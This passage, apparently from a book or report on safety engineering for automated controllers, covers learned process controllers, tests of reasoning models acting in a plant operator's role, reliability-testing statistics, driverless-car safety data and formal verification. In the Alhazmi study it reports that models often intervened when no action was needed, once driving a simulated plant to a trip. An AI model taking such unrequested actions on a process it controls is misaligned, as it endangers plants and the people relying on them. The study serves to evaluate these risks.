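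Some processes aren't safe when everything is switched off. A reaction that gives off heat may need cooling and stirring until it is over, so a shutdown that cuts power to the pumps could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Safety then depends on equipment that has to keep running, such as a backup water supply or a system that injects a chemical to stop the reaction. HSE treats all of this equipment as part of the protection and asks for sensors that detect its failure as directly as possible. For example, if a stirrer loses its blades, the shaft keeps turning at the right speed but takes less force to turn, so force is the better thing to measure.

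Designers can reduce needless automatic shutdowns by requiring several sensors to agree, but this can make the system miss real dangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor misses 1 real danger in 100 and gives a false reading on 1 quiet day in 100, independently of the others. If two sensors must both detect danger before the plant shuts down, false shutdowns fall from 1 quiet day in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but missed dangers rise from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100.

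| What triggers the trip | Real dangers missed | Days with a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Both of two sensors | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three sensors | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is a common compromise because it makes both missed trips and false trips less likely than with a single sensor. The right choice depends on which mistake is worse. Bridges reproduces a hazard study of storage spheres in which the inlet valve closes only when two level sensors agree. The spheres can overflow into one another through a connecting pipe, so a missed trip there is less serious than at a reactor.

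### Learned controllers in working plants

Companies have begun to use learned controllers for routine control in chemical plants. The best-documented case is a distillation column in Japan that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had never kept the liquid level in the column steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

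The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement-learning program for such tasks. Such programs learn by trial and error, using a score that engineers define in advance. This one was trained on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran the column by itself for 35 days at a plant then owned by the chemical company JSR.

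The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after about a year of tests. Yokogawa (2023) claims the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control and coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that the controller has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The steam savings are relative to people turning valves by hand, so they don't show that a learned controller beats a good conventional one. ENEOS chose this column because it didn't want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well.

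The companies kept the other safety layers. For six months operators reviewed the program's suggestions and entered the ones they accepted. When the program took over, fixed rules limited what it could do, the alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". Returning to manual control requires operators who can still do by hand what they once did every 15 minutes, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that this skill will fade.

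Yokogawa installed a larger system at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that removes acidic gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) describes introducing the system in three phases and reports early savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acidic gases, and about 5 percent in electricity. These are also company figures, published before the detailed evaluation was complete. Engineer Live's *AI agency* says that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained fully intact.

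These deployments are evidence that a learned controller can do useful routine work with conventional protection in place, but they are weaker evidence about fast emergencies. If people could manage the Japanese column with an adjustment every 15 minutes, they could probably also notice a bad controller and switch it off. Four years is also too short to learn much about a fault that occurs once in ten years, which is roughly the rate that HSE accepts for ordinary control equipment. In its technical guidance, much of which rests on documents from the 1980s and 1990s, HSE still calls using a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

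### Can a reasoning model take the operator's place?

Alhazmi instead tested AI in the operator's layer, using large reasoning models with no special training for the task. These are general-purpose language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Alhazmi works at the technology centre of SABIC, a Saudi chemical company, and his industry could profit from the idea, though he declares no competing interests or outside funding.

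The plant was a simulation called the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test for control engineers based on a real chemical process. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 controls, and it becomes unstable without active control. It shuts down if, for example, the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals or the temperature reaches 175 °C. Each simulated episode lasted 48 hours unless the plant shut down earlier.

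The model's authority was narrow. The control software called on it when an alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times an episode, and gave it a summary of the plant's condition. The model then named a likely cause from a list of 12 and chose one action:

- change one of nine targets of the basic controllers, within set limits
- switch on one of two ready-made protective functions
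- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25 percent cut in production
- do nothing
- order a shutdown, which counted as a failure

The model could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked each proposed action against fixed limits and, for more complicated actions, ran a 6-hour simulation to see whether the action would trip the plant. If the program rejected the proposal, the model could try once more.

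Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, for a total of 39 episodes. The basic controllers could cope alone in five scenarios, always let the plant trip in five, and could not deliver a requested change in the product in three. Basic control kept the plant within its safety limits in 24 of the 39 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both did so in all 39, Sonnet-5 with less reasoning did so in 38, and GLM-5.2 in 37. Across these four setups, the plant tripped in 3 of 156 episodes.

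The comparison with basic control makes the model look better than it should, because Alhazmi had disabled the two protective functions in the basic version but allowed the model to switch them on. A conventional controller with both functions on also kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes. A fixed rule table, a short list of standard alarm responses written before the main experiment, could also switch the functions on, and it produced the same outcomes for the plant as the model did. On this test, anyone with the ready-made functions and a few sensible rules could do without a reasoning model.

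The rule table rarely found the cause of a fault. In the 15 episodes that basic control always lost, the rule table identified the fault in 2, and Sonnet-5 identified it in all 15. Knowing the cause could matter when a fault has no ready-made remedy, but the experiment included no such faults. The scoring was generous, because an episode counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right. Its final diagnoses were less accurate.

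The three trips had different causes. In one, Sonnet-5 with less reasoning mistook a problem with the mixture of raw materials for a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly but then changed its diagnosis. In the third, GLM-5.2 interfered with a disturbance that the basic controllers would have handled alone, until a vessel ran empty. The models acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that called for no action, and one of those 42 ended in a trip.

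Alhazmi also repeated the main experiment without the checking program, and Sonnet-5 again succeeded in all 39 episodes. He concludes that the good decisions came from the model and that the checks are a separate layer of protection. But the experiment is weaker evidence that the checks protect the plant. In the main experiment, the 6-hour simulation never rejected an action, and in the trips that developed over a longer period, each action looked acceptable when the program checked it alone. The program also had no information about which disturbance had struck the plant.

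A trip rate of 3 in 156 is not comparable to an operator's failure rate of 1 in 10, because many of the episodes needed no response and Alhazmi had chosen the others so that the protective functions could save the plant. He made no comparison with human operators and claims no safety integrity level. Because there were only 39 episodes, Sonnet-5's true success rate could still be as much as 9 percentage points below that of the fully equipped conventional controller.

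Speed wasn't much of an obstacle either. The simulation applied each accepted action after a modelled delay of three minutes, however long the model really took to answer. In one scenario, the alarm sounded after 2.9 hours and the plant under basic control tripped at about 6 hours, which would have given an operator about three hours to respond. The results help show whether AI could assist with slow, confusing faults, but they don't show that it could handle a reactor with 15 seconds to spare, where the three-minute delay alone would be far too long.

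### The timber dryer and the drifting sensor

According to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, the Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents by having them monitor a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The agents had to diagnose faults and could request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm sounded.

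The magazine doesn't name the models or say how many attempts they had, so we can't tell from the test how often AI would make this mistake. Spoiled timber is also a much smaller loss than a burst reactor. But the fault is realistic, and it's hard for people to spot too, because no single reading from a slowly drifting sensor looks wrong. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, stresses that an agent is only as good as the information its tools provide. RISE is therefore working on ways to label industrial data with what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable. A reading of 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but would mean a serious fault in a cooling system.

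Alhazmi found something similar in the scenarios that required a change in the product. Sonnet-5 ignored one of the requested changes in all three runs when the summary listed the target and actual values side by side. It made the correction every time when the summary also stated the difference between them. His summaries included comparisons between related instruments, which might help a model notice a drifting sensor, but he didn't introduce any sensor faults, so his experiment didn't test this.

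A plant can catch many faults of this kind without AI. HSE recommends comparing the shutdown system's and the control system's readings of the same quantity. If only one sensor drifts, the gap between the readings grows, and a simple alarm on that gap can alert someone long before either reading looks abnormal. This requires a second sensor, and it fails if both sensors drift together, for instance because the same deposit builds up on both.

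## Can testing show that a controller is safe enough?

Technicians can learn a lot about a shutdown valve by closing it once a year. Testing can also show that a whole controller is safe enough if the required failure rate is modest, such as the one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours that HSE accepts for ordinary control equipment. Aircraft need rates so low that testing for them would take hundreds of thousands of years.

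### How long does a test have to last?

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. A tester who wants a confidence of C looks for the rate at which a clean run of t hours would have had only a 1 − C chance of happening. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

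λ = −ln(1 − C) / t

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3 divided by the hours of testing.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
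| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure lengthens the test, because the bound on the failure rate is then 4.7, rather than 3, divided by the test hours. The same arithmetic works for equipment that acts only on demand, such as a shutdown system. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure.

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test presents the same situations as real use in the same proportions, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the controller afterwards. If several units are tested together, they must also meet different situations. Testing one autopilot on a thousand different afternoons provides much more evidence than testing a thousand autopilots on the same calm afternoon.

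Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that it is reasonable to require no more than one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They argue that the difficulty is finding out whether a given system meets the requirement.

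### Does finding and fixing bugs shorten the test?

Developers normally test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, rather than run it unchanged for years. Statistical models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) asked whether such models could make it feasible to show that software has a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

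The two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on only 0.08 percent after the sixth. The researchers set a target of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, for a controller that processes 10 inputs a second. They assumed that later repairs would keep cutting the failure rate by the same factor. On that assumption, the program would reach the target after its 23rd repair, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would wait about 340,000 years to see one. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

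Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the test records of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later testing has mostly rare ones left to find. In some large systems, about a third of faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with enough such faults can fail fairly often, even though testing is unlikely to reveal any particular one.

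Running the tests faster than real time helps only slow systems. According to Butler and Finelli, if a program handles one input a day and testers can run it ten times a second, the same test could take 1.3 years. A flight controller already handles ten inputs a second, so the test would take more than a million years. Testers also have to decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

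Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could accept a much less strict requirement, or they could stop trying to prove by experiment that a controller meets the original one.

### How far would a car have to drive?

Cars face a far looser safety standard than airliners, so it should be easier to show by testing that they meet it. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), bases its calculations on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours.

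| What a developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after driving with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent better than people's | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

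The first row uses the zero-failure formula with miles in place of hours. In the last row, the distance for deaths is 40 times as long, because a fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers will still kill people occasionally, and the developer has to count enough deaths to tell the two rates apart. For an improvement of 5 percent, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

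The safety standard set by human drivers also changes over time. The United States had 1.73 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1994, and better cars brought much of the improvement since then. A driverless car that is as safe as human drivers in one decade may therefore be less safe than human drivers in the next.

Using more cars would gather the evidence faster, but still too late to inform the decision to put them on public roads. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, correctly calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Those cars would be carrying passengers on public roads before anyone knew their death rate.

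### What have driverless cars shown so far?

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service with published mileage. Its published city totals add up to about 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel through the end of June 2026.

The evidence on ordinary crashes and injuries is now strong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues, which compared 56.7 million of Waymo's miles with human driving and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that this peer-reviewed study found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians. Waymo more recently claims 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where average drivers would have had 58, a difference far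 too large to be luck.

Much of this research comes from the company itself, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a study of about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that people don't report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies had to report even a scraped underside. So the IIHS went through 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that people would have reported only 22 percent of them. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage.

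*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The average human driver has an older car without modern safety features, which could explain some of the difference, so the study also compared Waymo with drivers of the newest cars with driver-assistance systems. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers.

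Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. They are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and that figure requires a record with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death in the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate includes such cases, so a fair comparison has to count it. Even if it were the only death in all 271 million miles, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human figure of 1.09, though the true rate may be far lower.

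Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, about ten more months without another death would bring the bound down to 1.09. Driving the 11 billion miles that might reveal a 20 percent improvement would take over 50 years, though a much larger improvement would be detectable sooner.

Fewer serious injuries suggest fewer deaths, but this assumes that the machine's worst crashes are the same kinds of crash as its ordinary ones, only rarer. A self-driving car avoids many common fatal mistakes that drunk or drowsy drivers make, but it might make a rare mistake that no human would, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle at speed.

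Small samples can mislead even when the overall record is good. Waymo says that average drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, and that its cars had none. But at that rate, average drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time.

### Can simulation make up the missing miles?

A simulator can run many cars at once, faster than real time, without anyone getting hurt. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the roads with realistic traffic to expose failures nobody had thought of. In about 6,000 runs, which took 936 hours of computing, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed about 4 times per 1,000 miles. That is roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

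As that result shows, testing can reveal a bad controller quickly, because a high failure rate takes few miles to measure. Showing that a controller is good takes far more miles and a far better simulator. In this test, the software received perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so the test could not reveal failures of the cameras or other sensors.

Testers can also search for failures by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child runs out between parked cars once in 10,000 hours of driving. If a controller handles 3,000 simulated versions of this without a collision, the zero-failure formula puts its chance of failing below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such collision in 10 million hours. Showing this on the road would take 30 million hours of driving instead of 3,000 short simulations.

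The multiplication gives an accurate failure rate only if the testers know how often children run out and the simulated children behave like real ones. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous situation the testers failed to list, however often it occurs. A search that ignores how often each situation occurs can still find faults to repair, but it can't give a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini likewise regard stress tests of software as useful for debugging but a poor measure of reliability.

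### How much can earlier evidence add?

Engineers know something about a controller before they test it. For example, they may know that an experienced team built it with a proven method. Bayesian statistics combines such prior belief with test results to give the probability that the controller will keep working, which the zero-failure formula doesn't provide.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior belief with two numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, they stand for a failures in b hours of earlier experience. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another t hours is

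P(another t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

They first consider an observer with almost no prior opinion, for whom a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t), so after any period without failure, the program has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

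They then suppose that a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours and has just passed a 1,000-hour test. By the formula, the observer without an opinion gives it a 0.1 percent chance of lasting a million more. To reach 50 percent after the same test, another observer would have to start with a more favorable belief, such as a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. This observer already gave the program a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test added only 4 percentage points.

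A strong prior belief that a controller is safe is legitimate if something supports it. The development method's record might do so, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 92 percent, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new controller misses its target. Few developers can show that even one earlier product met a target of one failure in a billion hours. A good method and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the gain dramatic.

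### When does old evidence stop counting?

A controller's record is weaker evidence about later versions of its software than about the version that produced it. Programmers may introduce a worse fault when they repair one, a risk that Littlewood and Strigini say most of the statistical models ignore. They think the only way to be confident that this has not happened is to run the new version for a long time. For example, decades of A320 flights were weak evidence about the new software version that Airbus withdrew after Flight 1230 pitched down. The problem arises more often with driverless cars, because their developers update the software regularly and the mileage total covers many versions.

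A controller's failure rate can also change with its surroundings, because a software fault causes a failure only when the surroundings produce the inputs that trigger it. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the institute warned that this sample was small. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes linked to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the crash record there had not revealed this weakness.

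Faults that every unit shares also weaken fleet data. Driverless cars running the same software may all misjudge a new kind of road sign on the day it goes up, whereas if one taxi driver misjudges it, her colleagues may still get it right. Years of data on separate, minor crashes are little help in estimating the chance of so many cars failing at once.

### Why don't two programs fail independently?

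Spare equipment guards against parts that break at random, but two copies of one program give the same wrong answer to the same input.

Separate teams could instead write several programs from one specification, and a voting device could overrule any program that disagrees with the rest. Butler and Finelli show the appeal of this approach with an example in which three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Testers could measure each program's failure rate in a reasonable time and use those rates to calculate the chance of joint failure. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

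In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but several of them failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Butler and Finelli mention a debate about the credibility of such experiments, but report that other researchers confirmed the result.

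Programmers may make the same mistakes, for instance by misreading the same sentence. Even if they don't, their programs may fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is difficult, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the difficult inputs, independently of the other, and never on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Both fail on a hundredth of the difficult inputs, which is 1 input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

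Using several separately written programs is still better than using one. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider the evidence for some gain clear. But no experiment can settle how large the gain is for a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs fail independently and that the system fails once in several billion hours, when it actually fails hundreds of times more often.

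According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let a plant's owner assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would be enough to support that figure. An owner who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection, so that the plant's safety did not depend on a failure rate too low to confirm by testing. If a controller has to meet a stricter target by itself, engineers need another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof about its design.

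## What can be proved about a controller before it acts?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Testing only samples a controller's behaviour, but a proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to try. It can rule out a failure that a test fleet might take centuries to encounter. The result holds for the real machine only as far as the model matches it.

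### The ingredients of a proof

A proof about a controller usually has four ingredients:

1. a model of the process, meaning equations or rules for how it changes
2. a model of the controller: what it measures, how often, and what it may do in response
3. a requirement precise enough to be true or false, such as "the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero"
4. an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that guarantees the requirement

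A short proof can cover unlimited time by using an invariant, which is a condition that no step can break. If the condition holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps.

The requirement alone rarely works as an invariant. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres a second has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A useful invariant must exclude every state from which harm is already unavoidable. In a chemical reactor, that would mean every state in which a runaway reaction can no longer be stopped.

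A controller makes decisions at separate moments while the process it controls changes continuously, a combination engineers call a hybrid system. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes KeYmaera, a program that helps people prove theorems about such systems by breaking them into parts. It can search for invariants automatically, but if the search fails, a person has to find one. Researchers have used KeYmaera on train control, car control, air traffic management and surgical robots.

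### A car that can always stop

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Every ε seconds its controller measures the distance d and the speed v. Until the next measurement, the car either accelerates at a rate of at most a or brakes at a rate of b.

A car that brakes from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The invariant is that it always has at least this much room:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

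Braking preserves this condition because in t seconds the car travels vt − bt²/2, and the distance it still needs to stop shrinks by the same amount.

Accelerating could break the condition, so the controller has to check first. In one cycle the car covers vε + aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aε, from which it needs (v + aε)²/(2b) to stop. Added together and rearranged, the distance it needs is

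v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(vε + aε²/2)

The controller may accelerate only if d is at least this large, and otherwise it must brake. At 20 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres. The first 40 metres are the ordinary braking distance. The other 2.8 are needed because a controller that has chosen to accelerate cannot brake until the next cycle, up to 0.1 seconds later.

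Neither step can now break the invariant, so a car that starts with enough room will not hit the obstacle, however long it drives. The proof holds no matter how the controller chooses between accelerating and braking when the rule allows both.

It depends on the numbers. Suppose the car has exactly 42.8 metres, accelerates for one cycle and then brakes, but one assumption is false.

| What differs from the model | What happens |
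|---|---|
| The road is wet and the car brakes at only 3 m/s² | It hits the obstacle at 12.8 m/s |
| The computer freezes and the car accelerates for 0.5 seconds | It hits the obstacle at 10.7 m/s |
| The obstacle is moving towards the car at 2 m/s | They meet at a closing speed of 9.3 m/s |
| The true distance is 1 metre less than the sensor reading | It hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s |

The algebra is correct in every row. Engineers can allow for the wet road by using a pessimistic value of b in the same formula, which raises the distance from 42.8 to 70 metres. A moving obstacle requires a different model. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the proof doesn't apply, because it holds only when the car starts with enough room to stop.

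### Proofs about the ACAS X collision-avoidance logic

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS. Both advise pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores, computed beforehand, that penalize a near collision heavily and disturbing the pilot slightly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) estimates that a direct proof about this table would have to consider at least half a trillion cases.

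Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They first worked out a safe region for each advisory without using the table. This region is a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They then compared the table with these regions.

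*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a paper on reusing such proofs, gives the theorem in a compact form. With words in place of most symbols, it reads:

safe start → [(a new advisory that passes the safe-region test, or no change; the pilot's acceleration; motion)\*] no near collision

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the result holds for every possible outcome of those steps. The safe region serves the same purpose as the stopping distance did for the car.

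The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot starts to respond within a set delay, typically 5 seconds, and then changes her vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If she holds level for 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at the minimum rate, she needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advisory is safe only if the aircraft will take longer than that to meet.

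The table contains scores for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues checked them against the safe regions in about 8 days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a counterexample wherever the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another advisory would have met it.

The researchers checked the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advisory against the strictest condition, that an advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, and found about 15 billion counterexamples. Most of these were less serious than they seem, because the designers deliberately made ACAS X start with mild advice and strengthen it later if necessary, to avoid disturbing pilots. The researchers therefore proved a second theorem that allows for one later correction. With that allowance, the number of counterexamples fell to between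 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard they assumed the pilot would respond.

In one counterexample to the strict condition, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. They will pass in 20 seconds, and if the first aircraft keeps climbing, it will pass about 560 feet above the other. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off promptly, and receives no further advice, will pass within about 30 feet of the other aircraft.

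In another case, both aircraft were descending, the higher one faster. The table's advisory for the lower aircraft was to maintain its descent, and no later advisory could correct this. Even the strongest descent advisory could not then get it out of the way in time, whereas an immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

The ACAS X team had already found the do-not-climb problem through simulation and was correcting it in a later version. The proof also gave the team a systematic list of encounters to test. Some of these encounters may be harmless, because the researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

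Jeannin and colleagues also proved less about ACAS X itself than their paper's title might suggest. They checked the table only at its stored points, but the real system also calculates scores between those points. They also assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. They call the comparison a thorough test but "not a verification".

Assuming that the other aircraft flies straight is a serious limitation, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues instead treated the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, from certain starting conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other does within stated limits. This guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the pilot still has to choose the right manoeuvre. The limits are unavoidable, because no strategy can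 guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

None of these theorems would have covered the Tupolev at Überlingen, because a proof about a system's advice helps only if the crew follows that advice. The Tupolev's crew followed someone else's instruction to descend when the TCAS advisory was to climb.

### The Remote Agent and the error that testing missed

Software that runs several tasks at once can fail because of timing. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and an error may appear in only a few of them. Testers have little control over the order, so they may repeat the common ones thousands of times and never see one that causes the error. A model checker is a program that checks every order that a simplified version of the software allows.

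NASA tried this on the Remote Agent, an AI system that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues analysed part of its code in 1997 and found five errors, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One error was in a task that watched for problems on board. The task checked whether anything had happened and, if nothing had, went to sleep until the next signal. If a signal arrived after the check but before the task was asleep, the task missed it and stayed asleep.

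The Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70 percent of its objectives, but it then stopped carrying out commands because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This deadlock came from the same gap between checking and sleeping, in a different part of the program. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not revealed it.

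The 1997 analysis could not have found this error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after it ended. The analysts also meant to evaluate the method rather than check the whole spacecraft. After the failure, a group at NASA tested whether formal methods would have caught the error. They knew only that the problem involved communication between two parts of the software. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code on Friday, others built a model of them, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. It helped that the group knew an error existed and that the code looked familiar from the 1997 analysis.

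The method was also laborious. The first analysis took about 12 person-weeks of modelling, which reduced 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and then a week of checking. The errors it found were real, but the analysts did not prove that the model kept every error in the original program, so the program could still have contained errors even if they had found none.

Deep Space 1 survived because it was healthy apart from the blocked component and could wait for help. Engineers on the ground found the fault by that afternoon and ran a new 6-hour scenario on the Friday. Freed, in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, adds that NASA originally intended the Remote Agent to control the whole mission but cut this to partial control during two non-critical weeks. The engineers also wrote a software fix but never sent it to the spacecraft, because they considered it insufficiently tested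 and a recurrence very unlikely.

### How do engineers verify a neural network?

The rule for the braking car fits on one line. A neural network may contain millions of numbers adjusted by training, none of which corresponds to a rule that an engineer wrote. But a trained network is still a fixed calculation, so engineers can prove things about it.

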